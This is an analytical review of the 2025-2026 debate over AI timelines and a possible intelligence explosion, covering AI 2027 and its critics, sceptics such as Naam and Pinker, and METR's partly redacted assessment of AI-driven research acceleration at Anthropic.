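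Few critics in this dispute have affected a forecast as measurably as titotal. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz held up titotal's work as a model of criticism, and said that the way to get such critiques was to publish a wrong answer at length and then listen.

One LessWrong member complained that the forecast's technical details seemed to be adjustable numbers chosen to support what the authors already believed. Lifland answered that he had tried not to do this but probably had done so to some extent, and he agreed that having so many adjustable numbers was a reason to distrust the forecast. He was reluctant to add a prominent warning because he feared that people outside the movement would then dismiss the work entirely. He later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuition and was highly uncertain.

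### What he disputed

Lifland kept the accelerating curve and raised the probability he gave it from 45% in the original model to about 90% by the time of his interview with AXRP. His main argument is that AI will eventually beat the best human at every task, however long, and its time horizon will then be infinite. A curve that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so he concludes that the doublings must speed up at some point.

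He also argued that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. An AI going from one-minute to two-minute tasks has to learn many unrelated facts and techniques, while going from a thousand years of work to two thousand mostly takes more of the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up a problem and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at those skills improves at all long tasks at once.

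titotal found the idea of an infinite time horizon unreasonable, since a person with an enormous amount of time could accomplish an enormous amount. Lifland replied that they were using different definitions. If a time horizon measured how hard a task is in itself, some tasks would always be too hard. In his model it measures how long the task takes a human, so an AI with an infinite time horizon only has to do whatever people can do, at least as efficiently.

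This shows that the curve could bend upwards eventually, but the forecast for 2027 depended on it bending soon. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, but his formula applied it from the start. He tried other formulas, found none that was better and equally simple, and kept the old one, with each doubling 8% easier than the last instead of 10%. In the interview, he called the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. titotal was right that there was little evidence for the choice, which still has a large effect on the forecast date.

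titotal and Lifland disagreed most deeply about whether to publish such a model at all. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on weakly supported models, and recommended plans that would work however AI developed. Lifland answered that nobody can avoid making assumptions about AI's timing. A student deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on how long lawyers will be needed, and if she ignores AI, she is assuming it is far away. He preferred a flawed model to intuition alone. This is a fair defence of making estimates, but a graph can persuade people who would have questioned the same guess in a sentence, which was part of titotal's complaint.

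### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the same month. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argued that success on benchmarks often fails to carry over to real work, and that organisations take years to change how they operate. They also expected the need for real-world trial and error to limit what even a very capable AI could do.

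The last point concerns the intelligence explosion directly, because it is a version of the objection about slow experiments. The point about organisations matters less, because in *AI 2027* the crucial work happens inside one company, before most of the economy has adopted the technology.

Alexander and his colleagues published a long reply in July 2025, disputing that people would adopt AI slowly and that research has a strict speed limit. In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* that November, the two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, and that if strong AGI arrived soon, AI would not be normal afterwards. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

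The joint essay was unusual in this dispute because both sides had to be willing to sign it. It narrowed their disagreement mostly to when strong AGI would arrive and what would happen next. Some readers concluded that nothing observable could separate the two views before strong AGI arrived. Lifland disagreed in 2026. He expected plenty of evidence before then, but worried that none of it would be obvious enough to change people's minds.

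### The model of December 2025

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project announced a new model of timelines and takeoff. It ties progress to "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency, rather than to the calendar, so progress in the model can slow when companies can no longer expand so quickly. Lifland noted that Anthropic's research staff had been growing at a rate that could not last into the 2030s, and that growth in spending on chips would also have to slow unless AI had begun to automate a good deal of work. Readers can change the model's assumptions on a website, and Lifland urged critics to pick the number they thought most wrong and explain why.

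The forecasts that came with it were later than those of April 2025. Kokotajlo's median for general AI moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's median for automated coding moved from 2030 to 2032, even though he now used an easier milestone, and he put general AI at 2035. Their most likely years changed less, staying around 2028 or 2029, and Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of general AI by the end of 2027. titotal's criticisms had helped with the design, but the authors did not attribute the later dates to critics alone.

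Some news coverage treated the change as a bigger retreat than it was. The model's front page first showed Lifland's results, and journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, whose dates were earlier. On 27 January 2026 the project published a clarification of how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". Mowshowitz had made a related mistake the previous summer, writing that Kokotajlo had moved his date to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post that he had moved it before publication, when it was too late to rewrite the story.

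### Grading the first year

In February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they did not want those to dominate the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

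The details were mixed:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

METR's time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's date, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

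The close race supported Harms, who had doubted that one company would be far ahead. It also fits Hanson's 2008 argument that leads do not last. The authors rejected Harms's objection when he made it, but later changed their assessment because of what the companies released.

New data also changed the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI was helping with research. AI 2027 came out before METR reported its experiment with experienced open-source programmers, who took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a comment under the grading post, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its original figure for early 2025 had been too high. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. The AI Futures Project thought this implied much less than a doubling in speed for AI research as a whole, since faster coding does not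 provide more computers for experiments.

### The 17% objection

A few months later, a reviewer of the scenario objected that the 65% figure was flattering because much of it came from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The most important prediction for an intelligence explosion was how much AI would speed up AI research, and the authors themselves scored that at only 17% of what they had predicted.

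Kokotajlo answered that the figure was so low because he and his colleagues had overestimated the starting point. The speed-up had risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower level. If, for example, they had predicted that AI would make research 10% faster at the start and 22% faster at the end, and the true figures were 0% and 12%, the speed-up would have risen by 12 percentage points, as predicted. Measured from the mistaken starting point of 10%, however, it would have risen by only 2 of the predicted 12 points, or 17%.

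Kokotajlo was right that progress had not run at 17% of the expected speed, and the reviewer corrected the article. But a lower line still matters, because it takes longer to reach any given level and the feedback loop depends on how much AI is helping now. Both the old and new figures were educated guesses. The programmers in METR's study had believed that the tools were speeding them up when they were actually slower, which is a reason to be careful with any estimate that relies on what users report.

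Kokotajlo added that the leading AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. The reviewer agreed that the sums were extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought customers would have been paying far more if benchmark scores reflected what AI could do in an ordinary workplace.

### April and August 2026

By early 2026, new evidence had begun to shift the forecasts back toward earlier dates. In an interview recorded before the next update, Lifland told AXRP that he might bring his dates forward a little because of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the rapid growth in revenue from the company's coding tool.

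The project published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April, and a reader asked in the comments what would change the authors' minds. One of them gave an unusually specific answer for an advocate, saying that an obviously accelerating trend in METR's measurements would make the forecast much earlier. A reliable trend in how much AI speeds up coding would be even better evidence, the author added, and revenue might also count, for instance if AI for coding looked likely to earn more than all software engineers combined.

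The 16 August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, built two of those measures into the model, using estimates of the coding speed-up and of revenue to work out how much more effective compute full automation would need. In the model, the speed-up from AI grows roughly exponentially while automation is still far off. If AI makes coders 20% faster now, for example, the speed-up later doubles to 40% and then to 80%. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people always remained better at some important coding task, which the update describes as unrealistic.

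titotal had criticised the same kind of choice in the RE-Bench curve, where a ceiling above the human level ensured that AI would pass it. The authors' reason is plausible, but the ceiling is still an assumption and not something the new data revealed. Revenue is at least easier for an outsider to check than a forecaster's intuition about thousand-year tasks. It is an indirect measure, though, since customers pay for AI that helps with their own work, and the forecast depends on how much it helps AI researchers with theirs. The project revised its dates again in November 2026, when it announced that the explosion looked likely to come in 2027 after all.

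## September to December 2026: Sceptics, new measurements and revised forecasts

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam quantified the objection from diminishing returns, estimating that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. The economics writer Noah Smith, who had persuaded Naam to write the essay after a long private debate, published it on his blog. Smith praised the argument but called himself "agnostic", because it rested on many assumptions and he thought people would have to wait and see.

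According to Smith, Naam had foreseen the solar and battery booms long before most people did, so his doubts were hard to blame on a dislike of bold forecasts. Naam agreed that AI was already helping to improve itself, and he expected it to do so one day without people. He sorted self-improvement into five types, from tools that make researchers more productive to a runaway loop ending in superintelligence. He also recommended a longer guide by Tom Cunningham to the many things people mean by self-improvement. He thought AI companies had made real progress on the first two types, but that the last would need a major conceptual breakthrough because returns to AI research diminish.

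In the earlier growth model, a loop sustains a steady pace when r is 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds roughly to an r between 0.1 and 0.2. With *a* at 0.3, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, an r of 0.2 makes each doubling of software take 2.3 times as long as the one before, and an r of 0.1 makes it take 6.5 times as long. Naam's figure is below 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. Naam also wrote "I could be wrong", and pointed out that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

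### Fifteen minutes without help

Naam drew much of his evidence from OpenAI's records of its own research. The company's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They were 80% reliable on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the year so far.

Public benchmarks had suggested that models could do much longer tasks. METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability. Epoch has a rule of thumb that five more points on its general index of AI ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly double the length of task a model can do. Naam used it to calculate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should manage about four hours and GPT-6 Astra about eleven. *AI 2027* had also implied about eleven hours by July 2026. Four and eleven hours are 16 and 44 times the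 figure from OpenAI's records. Naam acknowledged that the tasks were different, but he thought the gap was too wide for that to explain. *AI 2040*, a related project, had claimed that events were following *AI 2027* more closely than even its own authors had expected, and Naam used the gap to dispute this.

A modest failure rate compounds when an AI has to do many tasks in a row. An eight-hour day contains 32 tasks of 15 minutes. If an AI has an 86% chance of completing each one, and a single failure ruins the day's work, the AI will succeed on less than 1% of days. This exaggerates the problem, because real agents can notice a mistake and try again, but it shows why Naam thought AI was a long way from doing months of research alone.

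Naam's evidence is a weaker guide to how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI's figures show how often its models needed no help, but a researcher who corrects an AI once and then lets it finish may still save most of a day. Naam also cited a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. A company in that position could be working much faster than before and still be far from a loop that runs without people.

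Companies can also run many copies of an AI at once. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argued that this helps less than people think. In the experiments he found, extra agents solved many problems sooner, but their ability to solve harder problems levelled off very quickly. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. In terms of the growth model, Naam was arguing that *a* is small.

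OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, is awkward for Naam because many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. The proof alone does not show how much the extra agents contributed. Naam admitted that he had less experimental data than he would have liked. He listed things to track and made predictions about figures that Anthropic had just released, which his critics could use to show that he was wrong.

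### The price of progress and the speed of researchers

According to Smith's summary on his blog, Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agreed that AI progress had sped up but found that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

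This is evidence that *b* is above zero, which few informed advocates now deny, but whether it puts *r* below 1 depends on the unit of progress. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to raise its score on Epoch's index by ten points, and then $2 billion to raise it by ten more. The price of a point has doubled. But by Epoch's rule of thumb, each ten points quadruple the time horizon, so the first $1 billion might raise the horizon from one hour to four, and the next $2 billion from four hours to sixteen. The cost of each extra hour would then fall from about $333 million to about $167 million. The same spending shows diminishing returns when progress is measured in index points and increasing returns when it is measured in hours, as with the chess ratings that complicated Thorstad's argument.

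The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the opposing case, which *Noahpinion* presented alongside these two. In 2023 a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel argued that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI had suddenly improved. Both reward persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both let a machine practise thousands of times on problems whose answers it can check. He expected algorithms to improve radically faster once AI matched the best human researchers.

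He estimated that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI already works at about ten times human speed and needs no nights or weekends off. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a week has 168 hours and a normal working week has about 40. But with *a* at 0.3, 50 times as much work would make software improve only about 3.2 times as fast, before counting any increase in the number of researchers.

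Patel and Naam agreed more than this suggests. Naam also expected superhuman performance wherever machines can generate unlimited practice and check the results without waiting for people or the physical world, and he included formal mathematics and parts of coding. They disagreed about how much of AI research belongs in that category. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, but a researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works. Patel's comparison is therefore strongest for small experiments and weakest for those that need large training runs, and nobody had shown how much of the progress came from each kind.

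Smith came to doubt that the dispute mattered as much as its participants believed. He argued that at the current steady pace, AI would become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway. If some threshold did set off an explosion, halving the pace of progress might delay it only from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He may be right about the eventual result, but several years would matter a great deal to anyone trying to make AI safe before then. His confidence that slower progress would not help depends on the assumption that the explosion would outpace safety research.

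### Advocates question Anthropic's numbers

People who took an intelligence explosion seriously had meanwhile been questioning evidence that seemed to support their view. Anthropic had reported a survey in which its employees said that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood wanted Anthropic to state the views of senior staff precisely, and to stop including the survey in its reports if the company itself did not think it meant much. The author also said that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines.

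In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI research in an Anthropic risk report, and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of Anthropic's survey. It added that its earlier research had shown how badly people estimate such effects, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage of automation.

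METR's staff disagreed about how to do better. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. In a common economic formula, for example, if coding accounts for a third of research output, eight times as much code doubles that output (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa's conclusion depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. He labelled it his own opinion, noted that colleagues disagreed, and disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

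It was also unclear whether AI as a whole was improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared several curves by how well they predicted data the researchers had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This contradicts Naam's claim that there was no sign of it yet, but it gives little support to his opponents. Epoch attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and a new technique can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop.

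### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then obtained much better data. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and code, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

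The investigators had at first expected no great acceleration, for much the same reasons as the sceptics. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power, so a marked increase in pace would probably require remarkable growth in something else. By the end, most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagreed with one another, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

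The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that guess, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role at the end of 2025.

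Several other estimates for Anthropic were in circulation, and they did not all measure the same thing:

| Estimate | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times (Kwa, July) | A researcher's output | Amount of code merged |
| At least 1.5 times (Opus 5.5 system card, September) | Pace of progress | Anthropic's own assessment |
| 1.7 times (Haiku 5.5 system card) | Pace of progress | Benchmark scores |
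| 1.9 times (METR, November) | Pace of progress | Benchmark scores, with newer unreleased models |
| 12 times (staff, October) | Individual productivity | Informal polls on Slack |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the twelvefold average came from people using the most capable internal model and was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

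Advocates who took the polls literally would have to accept the sceptics' argument that extra research effort adds very little, because researchers would be 12 times as productive while progress was less than twice as fast. The comparison is unfair to the advocates in one respect, because employees had used the newest model for only a short part of the year that METR measured.

METR listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If its normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and automating more of the research could raise them more.

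The investigators found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Sceptics from Thorstad to Newman had relied on bottlenecks in their arguments, so this was potentially the most important finding in the report. It was also one of the least certain, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its current assessment.

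### Whether one doubling leads to another

Naam's 15-minute tasks and METR's doubled pace are compatible. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though they described early signs that this might change soon. METR therefore had good evidence against the claim that nothing was accelerating, but much less against Naam's claim that the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

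An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and a single doubling does not show how quickly later doublings will follow. Suppose that two years of progress at the old speed were enough to double Anthropic's speed. If each further doubling requires the same amount of progress, the next takes a year, then six months, then three months, and the whole series ends within two years. If each requires twice as much progress as the one before, the speed doubles every two years and there is no explosion. If each requires four times as much, the next doubling takes four years and the one after that eight.

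Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the first kind of case could mean superintelligence within a year, by a naive extrapolation, if the acceleration compounds. She also thought that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic had defined this threshold as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI rather than extra computing power was plausibly responsible.

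Anthropic's official position changed within days. It had told investors in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it filed an amendment to the prospectus saying that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explained that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. But outsiders can only test released models and cannot test the company's expectations about future ones.

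### Who changed their forecasts

Several prominent advocates revised their forecasts that month. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can take over AI research from people, from about 2030 to 2027. Corrections by titotal and Johnson had pushed his earlier model's forecast later, but by a smaller amount. Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, now expected very rapid progress.

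The revisions show that these forecasters respond to evidence, but no sceptic's argument prompted them to move in this direction. Even with the new measurements, forecasters had very little basis for choosing the shape of an accelerating curve, the weakness titotal had identified. One more year of faster progress makes acceleration more likely but does not show how steep the curve will become.

Zvi Mowshowitz was impatient with people who were surprised, and wrote on his blog, thezvi, that anyone making a major revision was probably right to do so but must have made a mistake before. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card, and people inside the companies had been saying for some time that the situation was grim. He also criticised METR itself and Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

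Mowshowitz had a point about the system card, which was public six weeks before METR reported. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and METR had found serious faults in the company's earlier reasoning on the same subject. A forecaster who gave Anthropic's figure limited weight until an independent group had examined the data was being careful, and should have revised sharply when METR broadly confirmed it. Mowshowitz's rule would be fairer if applied to someone who had dismissed the possibility outright. He conceded that people who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

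Sceptics could still answer that METR had measured one company with that company's own index. Smith noted in *Noahpinion* that readers had to make many assumptions to decide how much of the report to believe, and that Epoch's better-known public index showed AI improving at a rapid but steady rate. The forecaster Peter Wildeford replied to this kind of objection that the acceleration is visible only if one includes the companies' unreleased models. If so, progress will always look slower in the public record than it is, and a sceptic who relies on that record will be late to notice an explosion. Sceptics would also have to take a company's word for the most important data.

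### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material, and they did depend on it. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

A sceptic can therefore dispute the index, the confidence interval or the choice of starting date, but METR has already said that these are not its best evidence. If someone showed that the public case was worthless, METR could truthfully reply that its judgement rested on other evidence. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. In the argument over *AI 2027*, by contrast, titotal could run the model, and Lifland could not have answered that he had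 better reasons that he couldn't share.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

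McCandlish's second reason is serious if he is right about the danger, because anyone who believes that a feedback loop has begun should hesitate to publish instructions for strengthening it. But withholding the paper leaves the best evidence for an intelligence explosion with people who have a financial interest in how investors see it. Conclusions need less protection than methods, so Anthropic could let a few qualified sceptics read the full text in confidence and publish their verdict, which would reveal no more than METR's conclusions did. Mowshowitz preferred the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

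The redacted report was still better than none. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models and credit to use them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and broad access to its systems under a separate arrangement. They may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model design. If Anthropic interprets those categories narrowly, later reports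 could give critics much more information.

Access also affects who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists assume the people who build AI know best, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". The article was about press coverage of a resignation at Anthropic and appeared before METR's report. But the redactions make the problem worse, because critics outside the company cannot know what an employee knows, however good their reasoning is.

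### Alexander challenges Pinker

In September Scott Alexander, annoyed by the psychologist Steven Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker had spoken at a Singularity Summit and had long doubted that AI would threaten humanity. He declined the debate and replied with an open letter in the magazine *Quillette* that gave four arguments against the usual stories of catastrophe.

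Pinker's argument most relevant to the intelligence explosion was that stories of AI doom treat intelligence as a single quantity, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reported that he also criticised the thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips. He said it confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate and assumes that the machine would pursue one goal to an insane degree. He was more worried about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents with too few constraints, and he wanted careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control.

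Pinker admitted in the letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release their products so recklessly. He added that many of the people racing to build AI came from the group that had warned about it.

Alexander replied to the four arguments in order. On the first, he wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case requires nothing more philosophical than expecting the trend to continue past the human level. He then reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, after Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not count the trophies on a table when someone added one to two others, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 solved the problem easily. In 2023 Pinker noted another simple mistake and doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

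Alexander also offered evidence that intelligence can be treated as one quantity for practical purposes. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as Pinker himself had explained in his books, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI, Alexander cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any one benchmark. He also revived the parody about supersized machines, observing that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "bigger" has no exact meaning.

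This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" is too vague to use. It is also relevant to what Chalmers called the correlation obstacle, since it suggests that AI which improves at one thing usually improves at others. But developers have generally made models better by training them on more of everything, so the correlation may not hold for an AI that mainly improves itself at programming.

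Alexander's evidence does little to rebut the other half of Pinker's argument, that knowledge has to come from experiments. If it does, an AI that scores highly on every benchmark may still have to wait for results, and the length of that wait would greatly affect the speed of an intelligence explosion. Alexander wrote that improvement would level off eventually but that nobody had a compelling reason to say where. This defends a belief in superhuman AI but leaves open whether AI would get there by suddenly accelerating.

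Pinker had been making a version of this argument for some time. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania published an email exchange in which he suggested to Pinker that disputes over human intelligence tests had primed people to imagine a single scale for all species and machines. Alexander was defending such a scale, so he and Pinker had a real disagreement that evidence could help resolve.

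The rest of Alexander's letter was much less friendly. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would impugn Pinker's honour once he had dealt with the arguments. He accused Pinker of personal attacks, though Pinker had already denied making any and apologised for any accidental offence. Alexander joked that he had proposed a debate only because duelling was illegal, and said he would have enjoyed reading Pinker's own words back to him and watching him squirm.

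Both men passed some of the tests of engagement. Alexander quoted an opponent's argument and answered it publicly with evidence that readers can check. Pinker published his reasons and admitted a mistake that many sceptics had also made. Few people on either side of this dispute have made such an admission without being forced to. It should have made him more cautious about the next limit he proposed, because he had repeatedly underestimated the technology by judging it on its failures at the time.

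Alexander's mockery was dismissive, but he also gave an answer. Pinker's remark about who was racing to build AI also concerned his opponents' conduct more than their reasoning. His refusal to debate on stage was not evasive, since he had objected that such debates are a spectator sport, and a letter is easier to check than a live performance. Some advocates still thought he owed them a live debate, and the podcaster Liron Shapira discussed the question on his show. But Alexander agreed in his reply that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one for a different purpose.
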